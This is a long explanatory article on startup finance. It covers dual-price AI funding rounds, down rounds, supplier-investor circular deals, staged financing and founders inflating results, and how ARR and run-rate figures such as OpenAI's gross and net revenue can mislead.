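Some AI startups now sell shares at two prices within weeks and announce only the higher one. Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, said in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that the venture firm Benchmark had bought the first part of the round at a $250 million valuation, and that other investors paid more than four times that price a few days later. Newcomer relied on two unnamed sources for the lower price.

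The startup Aaru did something similar. StrictlyVC reported that its lead investor, Redpoint, invested a smaller part of its money at a $1 billion valuation, the same price other firms paid, but that Redpoint's average price was lower. This structure gives the lead investor a cheaper stake and lets the startup call itself a unicorn. Jason Shuman of the venture firm Primary Ventures told StrictlyVC that a huge headline valuation can also deter other investors from backing the startup's competitors.

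The average valuation at which investors bought their shares is more informative than the headline valuation. Suppose a lead investor pays $20 million for 10% of a startup, which values it at $200 million, and then another firm pays $5 million at a $1 billion valuation. The startup has sold about 10.5% of itself for $25 million, at an average valuation of around $240 million. Anyone who knows the total raised and the total percentage sold can calculate this average.

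The practice is still rare. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, cites Carta data showing only 20 such deals in the past six to twelve months. However, the deals were becoming more frequent in late 2025, and Carta's data covers only companies that use its software.

The amount raised can mislead too. According to PitchBook-NVCA, investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before it was announced, so the round brought in less new money than the headline amount.

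### Prices in 2026

Investors usually name rounds in order, starting with a small seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. The table gives PitchBook-NVCA's median pre-money valuations for US companies that raised money in the first half of 2026.

| Round | AI companies | Other companies | AI price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83 million | $44 million | 1.9 |
| Series B | $267 million | $134 million | 2.0 |
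| Series C | $648 million | $398 million | 1.6 |
| Series D and later | $4.25 billion | $644 million | 6.6 |

Carta's median seed valuation across all startups was $16 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 14% from a year earlier, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Early Stage Valuations Keep Rising, Down Rounds Growing Less Frequent* (2025).

If Marlow's second round counted as a Series A, its $50 million pre-money valuation would be a little above the median for other companies and well below the median for AI companies. AI companies that raise money may be growing faster than the others, so the gap in the table doesn't mean that adding AI to a product doubles what a company is worth. The last row also combines every round from Series D onwards, so its companies vary widely in age and size.

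Prices have also been rising quickly between rounds. In 2026 the median AI company that raised again did so at 2.2 times its previous valuation, compared with 1.6 times for other companies, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). Anthropic's pre-money valuation went from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months. Investors who pay the highest of these prices are assuming years of very fast growth. None of these figures include companies that couldn't raise money.

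### What a high price commits a company to

A company that sells shares at a high price has to beat that price at its next round or accept a down round, in which it sells new shares for less than the last investors paid. If Marlow had sold its second round at $10 a share instead of $4, it would have issued only 1 million shares for its $10 million. The headline valuation would have been $135 million, and the founders would have kept 59% of the company instead of 53%.

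Two years later, new investors put in $15 million at a valuation of $75 million before their investment. If Marlow sold second-round shares at $4, the price has risen to $5. If it sold them at $10, the price has fallen to about $5.50. This is a down round, and the second-round investors may have anti-dilution rights, which compensate them by letting each preferred share convert into more than one ordinary share. A "weighted average" right adjusts the number according to how many cheaper shares the company sells. A "full ratchet" gives the investors as many shares as if they had paid the new price.

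| Price of Marlow's second round (invented figures) | Founders own after the third round |
|---|---|
| $4 | 44% |
| $10, with no anti-dilution right | 49% |
| $10, with a weighted average | 49% |
| $10, with a full ratchet | 46% |

In every case, the founders own more of Marlow if they raise at the high price, even if a down round follows and the investors have a full ratchet, the harshest anti-dilution term. The ratchet would dilute the founders more if the protected investors had put in a larger share of the money, or if Marlow's value had collapsed. But dilution alone is a weak reason to turn down a high price.

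A better reason is that a high price makes the company harder to sell. Suppose a buyer offers $120 million for Marlow before the third round. The founders would receive about $70 million, and investors who paid $4 a share would double their money. Those who paid $10 would use their liquidation preference and only get their money back. *A Founder's Guide to Unicorn Creation* (Bartlett, 2023) explains that venture investors often have the right to veto a sale. The investors who paid $10 might well prefer to wait for a higher offer.

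A down round also hurts employees who hold stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. If the shares fall below that price, the options are worthless unless the company recovers. Around the time of its 2014 round, Square issued many options that let employees buy shares at $9.11. An employee who subtracted that from the $15.46 headline share price would have valued each option at $6.34, but Gornall and Strebulaev put its value at $2.85. When Square listed at $9, exercising the option would have lost the employee 11 cents a share. A company can replace such options with ones that have a lower purchase price, but this dilutes everyone else. A high valuation also helps with recruitment, so staff may read a fall as a sign they should leave.

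Founders therefore have strong reasons to avoid a down round. The company might sell below cost to keep revenue growing, which lowers profit, as in the earlier example of misalignment. Or it might keep the share price up by giving investors better terms. SpaceX did this in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed rocket launches. It promised new investors twice their money back in a sale, and its headline valuation rose by 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell by 67%. They add that SpaceX may not have meant to inflate its valuation, since investors were hard to find at the time.

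Bartlett argues that founders can generally expect to do better with a lower price and ordinary terms than with this trade. Suppose the newer of the two investor groups in the invented company accepts 10% instead of 15% for its $100 million, in return for the right to twice its money. The headline valuation rises from $667 million to $1 billion. In a $2 billion sale, ordinary shareholders get about $80 million more than with the lower price and ordinary terms. In a $500 million sale, they get $100 million less. The higher price pays off only in a very large exit, which most companies never have.

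Down rounds made up 17% of venture financings in the third quarter of 2023, the highest share in a decade, according to PitchBook figures cited by TrueBridge Capital. Crowdfund Insider reported that they were becoming less frequent on Carta by the third quarter of 2025. The recent figures may understate the problem, because a company that has lost value since its last round isn't counted until it sells shares at a lower price. AI companies also now raise money at shorter intervals, and PitchBook-NVCA warns that those with high valuations have little time to show the growth they need to avoid a down round.

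### When the investor is also the supplier

The price of a round is harder to interpret when the investor also sells to the company, as cloud and chip companies do when they invest in AI developers.

In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which would run Anthropic's models on Nvidia's chips.

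Microsoft and Nvidia pay Anthropic for shares, which they record as an asset, not a cost. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing power as it uses it, and Microsoft records those payments as revenue. Nvidia earns revenue when Microsoft buys chips for its data centres. If investors value Anthropic more highly in a later round, Microsoft and Nvidia can also record a gain on their shares.

Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's own money can come back to it as sales. The supplier appears to be growing and the AI company appears to be in demand, even if outside customers have paid for very little of the computing. In this deal, the two investors' $15 billion could cover at most half of Anthropic's $30 billion commitment. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

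A supplier may also pay more for the shares than an ordinary fund would. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 million in Marlow, and Marlow spends $8 million of it on computing that costs the cloud company $4 million to provide. The cloud company makes $4 million on the sales, so the shares cost it a net $6 million. This discount is real only if Marlow would otherwise have bought its computing elsewhere, so that the investment brought in extra sales.

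The usual defence is that the AI company really uses the computing power it buys. Microsoft has to provide working data centres to earn its $30 billion, and Anthropic needs them to train its models and serve its customers. Demand for those models has grown so fast that Anthropic more than doubled its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, in three months, according to a 2026 StrictlyVC headline. This is good evidence that the sales are not a sham.

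A supplier's sales to an AI company may not last, even if the company uses every hour of computing it buys. If the company charges its customers too little to pay for that computing, the supplier's revenue depends on investors continuing to put in money. If they stop, the supplier loses a customer at the same time as its shares lose value. The AI company may still owe the rest of its purchase commitment.

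An outsider can test for this by comparing what a company's customers pay with what it owes its suppliers. Marlow's first-year revenue of $1 million more than covered its computing bill, so an investment from its cloud supplier would have been little cause for concern. If Marlow had instead promised to buy $5 million of computing a year, most of the supplier's sales to Marlow would have depended on the next funding round.

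## Find out what the next round will be decided on

Marlow, the invented insurance-software company, needed new investors only a year after its first round. Its first fund could have provided several years' money at the start, but venture investors rarely do that. They use staged finance, which means they pay in instalments and can stop if a company disappoints them. Founders therefore have a reason to improve whatever investors will look at before the next instalment, even when other work would do more for the business.

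### Why investors pay in instalments

Suppose a product will cost $10 million to build, has a one-in-four chance of working and will be worth $30 million if it works. An investor who pays for everything at the start spends $10 million for an expected value of $7.5 million. If the investor pays half, checks whether the product works and pays the rest only if it does, the expected cost drops to $6.25 million, which makes the product worth funding. Instalments can therefore help a founder who would otherwise get nothing.

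The gain depends on how reliable the check is. If half of all failing products look good enough to get the second payment, the expected cost rises to about $8.1 million, and the investor does better to refuse at the start. Repullo and Suarez (2003), in *Venture Capital Finance*, quote William Sahlman's explanation of why investors insist on a right to stop: an entrepreneur will "almost never stop investing in a failing project" while other people supply the money. Instalments also seem to make up for weak supervision. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors farther from a company split their money into more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them.

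An investor can write the test into the contract as a milestone, for example by promising Marlow a second payment once ten insurers have signed up. About 73% of venture financings included some condition of this kind in a 2003 study by Kaplan and Strömberg, which Wang and Wang (2007) cite in *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing*. Repullo and Suarez expect explicit milestones mainly in mature industries, where investors can compare a company with similar ones. Without such comparisons, the investor and the company agree on the first payment and negotiate again when the company needs more. Many AI startups are in that position, and investors they haven't met yet may decide on their next round.

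### Why a founder dresses up the figures

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, model the temptation as a game between one founder and one investor:

1. The investor pays for the first stage and keeps the right to abandon the project.
2. The founder runs the project and can make its short-term results look better than they really are, which Cornelli and Yosha call window dressing.
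3. The investor sees the results, but not how much the founder has flattered them, and either stops or pays for the next stage.
4. If the project continues, it eventually pays off and the two sides divide the proceeds according to their contract.

Window dressing helps the founder because bad results at step 3 can end the project. Cornelli and Yosha concluded in an earlier working paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), that a founder will always window-dress if the investor holds a plain mixture of debt and ordinary shares.

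Their remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can swap for a large block of shares. Good results make the investor more likely to swap, leaving the founder with a smaller stake in the company. A founder who exaggerates results is then less likely to lose the project but more likely to lose much of the reward.

For example, suppose a project has gone badly but still has a one-in-five chance of being worth $20 million if the investor keeps funding it. Making the results look better than they are, or window dressing, would cost the founder the equivalent of $1.5 million in effort and damaged reputation. On plain terms, the company owes the investor $5 million and the investor also owns 20% of the shares. The founder would get $12 million from a success, so keeping the project alive is worth $2.4 million to the founder, more than window dressing would cost. On convertible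 terms, the investor would respond to good results by swapping the loan for 70% of the shares. The founder would then get only $6 million from a success, so keeping the project alive is worth $1.2 million, less than window dressing would cost.

The 2003 paper concludes that a well-designed convertible prevents window dressing. Another version of the working paper claims only that it reduces it.

Ordinary venture terms probably don't have this effect, although most venture investors hold convertible securities. Wang and Wang put the share at 93% of venture investments in 2005. But each of Marlow's preferred shares converts into one ordinary share, so the founders give up nothing extra after a good year. Good figures raise the price of the next round, which helps the founders keep more of the company.

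### A discount campaign or better retention

Another invented company will be worth $20 million if it closes its next round and nothing if it doesn't. Its founder has time for one project before meeting investors. Improving customer retention would add $4 million to the company's value but would hardly show in this year's figures, so the chance of funding would stay at 40%. A discount campaign would take $1 million off the company's value, but the extra growth would raise the chance of funding to 70%.

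With the retention work, the company has a 40% chance of being worth $24 million, for an expected value of $9.6 million. With the campaign, it has a 70% chance of being worth $19 million, for an expected value of $13.3 million. The campaign would still have the higher expected value if it raised the chance of funding to only 51%.

The company can't survive without the round, and the campaign gives it the higher expected value, so this is not yet misalignment with profitability. Suppose instead that the company could carry on without new money and would be worth $10 million, plus the $4 million from retention or minus the $1 million from the campaign. The expected value is then $18 million with the retention work and $16 million with the campaign. The campaign is still the better way to raise money, but it is now the worse choice for the company. With these numbers, the retention work is better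 whenever the company would be worth more than about $3.3 million without the round. A founder whose customers already cover most of the costs can therefore care much less about what investors look at.

### When investors see through the campaign

So far the investors have taken growth at face value, but experienced investors know that founders run discount campaigns and can mark down the figures to allow for them. Suppose the campaign raises growth from 70% to 100% at the company that is worth nothing without the round, and investors subtract 30 points from every growth figure they see.

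If the founder runs the campaign, investors correctly conclude that underlying growth is 70%, and the chance of funding is 40%. If the founder skips it, investors see 70% growth, assume that underlying growth is 40%, and the chance of funding falls to perhaps 15%.

| How investors treat growth (invented figures) | Expected value with retention work | Expected value with discount campaign |
|---|---|---|
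| They take it at face value | $9.6 million | $13.3 million |
| They assume that every founder discounts | $3.6 million | $7.6 million |
| They can check who pays full price | $9.6 million | $7.6 million |

In the second row, the campaign fools nobody, but the founder still has to run it because investors have already marked the company down. The founder's expected payoff is $7.6 million, compared with $9.6 million if the founder reported honest figures and investors believed them. The founder can avoid this loss, as in the third row, by showing which customers pay full price and how many of them stay, so that investors have no reason to mark the company down.

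*Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement* (Laux, 2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model. First, the founder and investors sign a contract, and the founder chooses how hard to work and how much to manipulate the company's results. After a performance report comes out, investors decide whether to keep the founder or bring in a professional manager. Finally, the founder and investors share what the company earns. Investors correctly predict how much the founder will manipulate the results and allow for it in the terms they accept.

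A capable founder always produces a good report in this model. A weak founder produces one with probability *m*:

*m* = (1 − *a*)(*B* − *Y*) / *k*

Here *a* is the chance that the founder turns out to be capable, *B* is the personal value of staying in charge, *Y* is the payment the founder gets for leaving, and *k* measures how hard it is to manipulate the report. In Laux's numerical example, *a* is 0.6, *B* is 2, *Y* is 1.39 and *k* is 1.6. With these values, about 15% of weak founders get a good report and keep their jobs.

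Paying the founder 2 to leave would completely remove the motive to manipulate. But investors could then expect at most 4.32 back from a project that needs 4.78, so they would refuse to fund it. A founder who needs that much outside money can get it only with a contract that leaves some reason to manipulate. Cornelli and Yosha's convertible doesn't solve the problem in this model, because the founder also chooses how hard to work, and a security that takes more from the founder after a good report weakens the motive to earn one honestly.

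The same reasoning applies when investors decide whether to pay for another stage. A larger next payment leaves less money to compensate a founder whose project they close, so the founder manipulates more and investors fund more weak projects. Laux expects manipulation to be more common in AI and biotechnology, where outsiders struggle to judge performance. An AI product can do well on hand-picked tests and still have little commercial value.

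Nobody has yet tested that prediction directly. The closest evidence Laux cites is a 2004 study by Guedj and Scharfstein of drug development. Companies with a single product moved drug candidates into the next phase of trials more often than established companies did, and those candidates were much less likely to succeed there. This fits the model, but a company with only one drug has good reason to continue testing it even if it hides nothing from its investors.

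### Manipulation across two rounds

In a theoretical model, Yung (2019, *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*) finds that staging can lead to either more or less manipulation than paying all the money at once. Plausibly, splitting the money into two smaller rounds gives a founder less to gain from exaggerating each time, but two occasions to do it.

*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015), a working paper on the same question, finds that manipulation in one round can encourage or replace manipulation in the other. Anti-fraud measures are more effective when they target the first round. Yung also finds that manipulation tends to persist once it has begun.

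One discount campaign could lead to another. Suppose a company doubles its revenue from $1 million to $2 million, including $300,000 from discounted customers who soon leave. The next investors will measure growth from $2 million, so the company has to replace that $300,000 before it can show any growth. Another campaign would be the quickest way to do that.

Discounts are legal, and a founder can describe them honestly, but some founders commit fraud. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collects fraud cases involving 614 US venture-backed startups.

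### What investors respond to

Before paying for faster growth, a founder should check that the next investors will care about it. The evidence suggests that whether they do depends on the company's stage.

*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms. The average firm looked at more than 400 companies a year and invested in about five. When choosing investments, 95% of firms considered the management team an important factor, and 47% considered it the most important. Firms also named the business model (83%), the product (74%) and the market (68%), but only 37% ranked any business factor first.

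Few of these investors valued a company by forecasting its profits and working out what they were worth today. The most common measure was how many times over they would get their money back. About 20% of firms, and 31% of early-stage investors, made no cash-flow forecasts. A founder's careful plan for reaching profit may count for little with such an investor.

As in any survey, respondents may not know, or may not admit, what sways them. The answers are also old, dating from November 2015 to March 2016, and most respondents had either graduated from top business schools or taken part in a training programme for venture investors, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (2016). In the published version, Gompers and colleagues (2020) describe the team as only "somewhat more important" than business factors.

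*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) describes an experiment that avoids the problem of self-reporting. It used AngelList, a website that introduces startups to angel investors, individuals who invest their own money. Over eight weeks in 2013, AngelList sent 16,981 emails about 21 real startups to 4,494 investors. Each email described the business and could include notable facts about the team, the existing investors and the company's traction (signs of demand such as revenue or user growth). The researchers randomly left out some of these facts, so investors saw different information about the same company.

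Investors who opened an email clicked through to the company's profile 16.5% of the time. Information about the team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, while information about traction and existing investors made no statistically significant difference. Investors who had never invested before responded to all three. When the researchers looked only at the complete emails that AngelList would normally have sent, traction appeared to matter more than twice as much. Startups with good traction tend to have other strengths too, so a founder who only studies which companies get funded could easily overestimate the value of growth.

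A click falls well short of an investment. Investors who clicked were about 15 percentage points more likely to ask for an introduction, but only 3 to 6 points more likely to invest. The startups were also very young, typically with two founders and three employees, and were seeking about $1.3 million.

Revenue growth mattered more in an experiment on later investments. For *Private equity investment criteria* (2019), Block, Fisch and colleagues asked 749 investment professionals to choose between hypothetical companies that differed in seven ways, including revenue growth, profitability and the managers' track record. Just over half of the participants worked for venture funds, and the researchers recruited from firms that had made at least one investment at Series A or later. Across 19,474 decisions, revenue growth had the most influence, followed by how much value the product added for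 customers and then the managers' track record. Venture funds gave more weight to growth than other investors did. They gave less weight to profitability than family offices, which invest for wealthy families, or funds that buy established companies did.

Moritz and colleagues (2022), in *VC investors' venture screening*, used the same seven criteria with 564 venture investors and also found that growth ranked near the top and profitability lower. The investors made their choices on a screen, with no money at stake. The ranking also depends on the range of figures offered, since a choice between 20% and 50% growth will sway people more than one between 20% and 25%. The participants could take the growth figures as true, whereas in a real deal they would have to wonder how the company achieved them.

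The company's stage helps reconcile the two kinds of experiment. A company with five people has little growth to judge, so angels look at who is running it. By Series A, investors have revenue figures to compare. Founders can't do much to make their career history look better in the months before a round, but they can change their growth rate. The temptation to run a discount campaign is therefore likely to be greatest from Series A onwards.

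### Growth targets for AI startups

In 2025 an investor in AI applications at Andreessen Horowitz said that reaching $2 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) in three months used to be impressive, and that "now we expect it within ten days". Peter Walker, who runs a research team at Carta, called the remark "rage-bait" in *2M ARR in Ten Days The New AI Standard VCs Demand* (2025). He assumes that "we" means very large funds investing in AI in San Francisco and almost nobody else. He roughly estimates that more than 95% of venture funds are smaller, and thinks many of these would back a company with impressive but less extreme growth and real profit margins.

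Walker is right about the number of funds, but the large ones have most of the money. The extreme target is therefore a poor guide for a founder who needs $3 million, but it is more relevant to one who expects to need $300 million later. The steep rise in AI companies' prices between rounds in 2026 also suggests that investors still wanted very fast growth.

The ten-day target also shows how little you can learn about profit from a growth figure. At $100 a month per customer, Marlow would need about 1,670 new customers in ten days to add $2 million of ARR. It would have collected at most $167,000 from them, and none would have had to decide yet whether to stay for a second month. If each had cost $1,200 to win, as in the earlier example, Marlow would have spent about $2 million. An investor who paid for that growth would be guessing whether customers would stay long enough for Marlow to earn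 that money back.

Founders can ask about all this well before they need the money. A fund that might lead the next round can tell them which figures were decisive in its last few deals at that stage, and whether it checks how many customers pay full price and how long they stay. If it does, founders have much less reason to choose the discount campaign over the retention work. If it looks only at total growth, they can approach other funds while they still have enough cash to wait for them.

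## Check what the revenue figure counts

The growth rate that investors look at from Series A onwards depends on what a company counts as revenue. Startups use several measures of revenue, sometimes under the same initials, and a founder who needs the next funding round has a reason to pick the largest.

### Four figures for one company

Recognized revenue is what a company has earned by providing its service. Marlow, an invented company, sells software to insurers. If an insurer pays Marlow $60,000 on 1 January for a year's use, Marlow has the cash at once but recognizes only $5,000 of revenue a month.

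Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of subscriptions that customers are paying for and will probably renew. Startups typically calculate it by multiplying the past month's subscription revenue by 12, according to The Information, a technology news site. Contracted ARR adds signed contracts that have not yet produced revenue.

An annualized run rate is the revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year, whether or not that revenue will recur. The period can be a quarter, a month or even one day, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

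Suppose ten insurers have each paid Marlow $5,000 a month since 1 January. Two more have signed up at the same price and will start in July. In March, another customer paid $30,000 for a one-off project. On 31 March, Marlow could give any of these figures:

| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result | Do auditors check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue since 1 January | Three months at $50,000, plus the project | $180,000 | Yes, if the company has an audit |
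| ARR | $50,000 × 12 | $600,000 | Not normally |
| Contracted ARR | $60,000 × 12 | $720,000 | Not normally |
| Annualized run rate, from March | $80,000 × 12 | $960,000 | Not normally |

Auditors give an opinion on a company's financial statements, which include recognized revenue. The other three measures usually appear in investor presentations and press releases, and no accounting standard defines them. Many young startups have no audit.

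Recognized revenue also has a weakness, because it covers only what a company has already earned. An investor can learn little from Marlow's $180,000 about a business that is three months old and has ten paying customers. ARR is more useful here if the customers stay.

Some companies also shorten "annualized run-rate revenue" to ARR. Maddox (2026) argues in the blog post *“ARR” stands for “Fraud”* that founders chose the same initials to benefit from recurring revenue's good reputation. Maddox offers no direct evidence of this motive, but anyone told that a company has $10 million of ARR should ask what the letters stand for.

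### Why ARR suited yearly software

ARR became popular in the 2000s with investors in subscription software companies. Business customers typically paid a yearly price for each employee using the product, and bought more subscriptions as more employees needed it. Customers who left early faced hefty cancellation fees, according to The Information, so last month's subscriptions were a good guide to next year's revenue. Contracts that had not started were fairly dependable too, with 80% to 90% of their value typically turning into ARR, according to Garfinkle's 2025 Fortune article, *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*.

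Nnamdi Okike of the venture firm 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that investors had already stretched "recurring" revenue to include less predictable income before the AI boom, because the method worked well enough.

It works less well for AI startups. Many of their customers are still experimenting, and sign up for a short trial, or pilot, that may lead to nothing. Others pay by usage, often by the token (a small piece of text that a model processes), so their bills can change sharply from month to month.

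Suppose an insurer pays Marlow $1 for each claim the software reads. The insurer sends 10,000 claims in an ordinary month and 50,000 in September, after a hurricane, so it pays $160,000 over the year. Multiplying September's bill by 12 gives $600,000, while multiplying any other month's bill by 12 gives $120,000.

Usage pricing can also make an annualized figure too low. A customer that sends 10% more claims every month will pay much more over the next year than 12 times its latest bill. An investor can learn more from a year of monthly bills for the same group of customers than from any single annualized figure.

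### A claim of $12 million

An invented AI startup tells investors that it has $12 million of ARR. It reached the total by adding four amounts:

| Part of the claim (invented figures) | What customers have paid or promised | Proper name |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million from live contracts | About $333,000 a month | ARR |
| $3 million from signed contracts that have not started | Nothing paid yet | Part of contracted ARR |
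| $2 million from annualized pilots | $500,000 for three months of trials | Part of a run rate |
| $3 million from the best week of usage fees, multiplied by 52 | About $58,000 in that week | Part of a run rate, if the week was typical |

The startup's ARR is $4 million, and its contracted ARR is $7 million. If usage fees bring in $25,000 in an ordinary week, its annualized run rate is $7.3 million, made up of $4 million from live contracts, $2 million from pilots and $1.3 million from usage. A founder could defend any of these figures if it were labeled correctly. The startup gets to $12 million only by mixing the measures and using its best week of usage fees.

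The difference matters a lot if investors value the company at a multiple of ARR. At 20 times ARR, the startup would be worth $240 million by its own count and $80 million by the strict count.

Like a discount campaign, the larger figure also makes it harder to show growth the following year. If the startup doubles its live contracts to $8 million and the next investors count only those, its ARR will appear to have fallen by a third.

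### Checking the customers behind the total

The best place to start is a list of customers with the date each began using the product, which separates the $4 million of live contracts from the $3 million that has not started. Between $2.4 million and $2.7 million of that $3 million would eventually become ARR at the rate Garfinkle gives for older software companies. An AI startup should expect less if its customers can leave easily or if the product still has to pass a technical test. Some startups also show investors a "sales pipeline", which consists of contracts that customers haven't signed. The Information describes it as the value of all the contracts that could close by the end of the year.

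After that, an investor can match the list against invoices and bank records to see who is paying, and for what. A live customer may be in a free period, or may have paid for something that will not recur, such as consulting work. The Information reports that some AI startups have included such work in ARR.

Pilots are a common problem here because the customer has paid. An investor at a leading venture firm told Garfinkle about a young defence company whose founder claimed $325,000 of ARR. When the investor asked at a second meeting how the deal had come about, the founder said it was a two-week pilot and that he had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying at the same rate. If the founder had annualized the pilot's fee, the customer had paid about $12,500. In such a case, it helps to know how many of the company's earlier pilots became yearly contracts, and at what price.

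Contracts also need checking for a right to cancel. One early-stage investor described startups that claim a new million-dollar-a-year contract when the customer can leave after three months without giving a reason, so only $250,000 is firm. The Information reports that some investors impressed by a startup's growth learned only during due diligence, the checks made before buying shares, that its customers could leave at any time without a fee.

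A right to cancel matters less if customers have had the chance to use it and stayed. Investors should therefore ask how much of the revenue comes from customers who have renewed. Many AI startups are too young to have yearly renewals, but they can still show how many of the customers who joined in a given month were paying three and six months later, and how much they were paying.

A headline revenue figure may cover very little time. In the summer of 2025, Cluely, which sells an AI assistant that it promoted as a tool to "cheat on everything", claimed to have doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. If so, it had added subscriptions worth about $290,000 a month, but nobody could yet know how many of the new customers would pay for a second month. Two investors mentioned the claim when Garfinkle asked about the pressure on startups to report fast growth.

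The customer list will also show whether one or two buyers supply most of the revenue. The Information reports that investors increasingly meet startups that have gone from nothing to $2 million of ARR within a few months, and often find one or two large customers behind the growth. The buyer is often a consulting firm such as PwC, which is usually testing the product to decide whether to resell it to clients. The startup gains a powerful sales partner if the test goes well, but loses most of its ARR at once if it goes badly.

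Suppose a consulting firm supplies $1.5 million of the invented startup's $4 million of ARR. An investor should work out what the company would be worth with only the other $2.5 million, and pay a price based on the full $4 million only if there is good reason to think the consulting firm will stay.

The last check is whether the company counts revenue before or after a partner takes its share. If the startup sells $1 million of its live contracts through a cloud company that keeps 20%, it receives $200,000 less than its customers pay. For the largest AI companies, the difference amounts to billions of dollars.

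### OpenAI's $68 billion and $50 billion

When a customer spends $100 through a partner that keeps $20, the AI company can report either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross accounting) or $80 of revenue (net accounting). Its profit is the same either way, but gross accounting makes its revenue look bigger.

In audited accounts, whether a company reports gross or net revenue depends mainly on whether it controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that supplies the service itself reports gross revenue, while one that only arranges a sale for someone else reports net. Companies have more freedom with the annualized figures they give to investors and journalists.

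In August 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $68 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors the figure was approaching $50 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a person familiar with the presentation, who said that the $68 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, while the new figure was net. The person said the gross figure had allowed a more direct comparison with Anthropic's numbers.

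This implies that Anthropic was reporting gross revenue, although the explanation comes from one unnamed person talking about a competitor. Anthropic had put its annualized revenue at $65 billion in July. Anyone comparing that with OpenAI's $50 billion would have concluded that Anthropic was far ahead, when the two companies' gross figures were close.

The $18 billion gap probably understates the effect of the accounting method, because the two figures were about two months apart. OpenAI told investors that its run rate grew by 77% in the third quarter. If that was growth in the net figure, the net run rate was about $28 billion at the start of July and still well below $50 billion in August.

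Share prices fell after the Financial Times published its story. Oracle, which has contracts worth billions with OpenAI, lost 5.5% that day. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost 8%, and Nvidia lost 2.9%. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August. The market had opened lower before the story appeared, so the story can't have caused the whole decline, but Wheatley reports that the losses accelerated afterwards.

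Investors had learned that OpenAI was receiving less of the money customers spent, and so had less to spend on suppliers such as Oracle. That is a sensible reason to sell a supplier's shares, even though OpenAI had not lost $18 billion of business. The selling also suggests that many people had taken the August figure to mean money that OpenAI could keep.

A second fall came in December. Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, writes that OpenAI ended November with an annualized run rate of roughly $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on 4 December and Nvidia's fell 8%. Nvidia's chief executive had appeared at a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so it's hard to say how much of either company's fall was due to OpenAI.

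OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that the company takes its income from active subscriptions in a month or a quarter and adds a yearly projection of customers' use of its products, based on recent use. The projection leaves room for judgement. Landymore also reports 50% growth between the second and third quarters, well below the 77% in the investor presentation. Both figures could be right if one compares the beginning and end of the third quarter and the other whole quarters.

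The full-year figure is lower still. OpenAI has projected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A company that grew quickly until September can have $35 billion of revenue for the year and end it with a $50 billion run rate. But if growth has stopped, that run rate implies revenue of about $50 billion next year, and an investor who pays for rapid growth needs other evidence that it will resume.

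### A run rate from one shopping day

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the advertising business had reached a $1 billion annualized run rate less than 200 days after its launch. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at an industry event that the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping and advertising.

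Maddox quotes a social media post claiming that OpenAI got the $3 billion figure by annualizing Cyber Monday alone. EconoTimes does not confirm this but warns that the pace may have reflected a holiday peak.

If the post is right, OpenAI made about $8.2 million from advertisements that day, compared with about $5.5 million on an average day at the earlier rate. An extra $2.7 million in actual sales would have added $1 billion to the run rate.

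OpenAI can't compare this Cyber Monday with the last one, as a shop with several years of records could, because its advertising business is less than a year old. Revenue for all of December and January would give a much better idea of how fast the business is growing. Annualizing a month's revenue with much confidence takes a full year of figures if the business is seasonal.

### Who sees the books

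Founders and investors often defend loose public revenue figures by saying that they don't mislead anyone who matters. An investor about to put $10 million into a company can ask for the contracts and bank records, and will ignore what the founder posted online.

There is some truth in this. The investor in the defence company discovered the two-week pilot by asking an ordinary question. The investors who spoke to The Information found the missing cancellation fees and the dependence on one or two buyers before they invested. In October, OpenAI gave the net figure directly to its prospective investors, when the public had been using the gross figure for two months.

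But professional investors don't always look closely. Garfinkle found that they may do an informal audit before a deal but more often rely on trust. An investor competing for a popular company may have only a few days to decide, and may worry that asking many questions will drive the founder to another investor. The cases that reach journalists also come mostly from investors who noticed the problem, since those who missed it can't report it yet.

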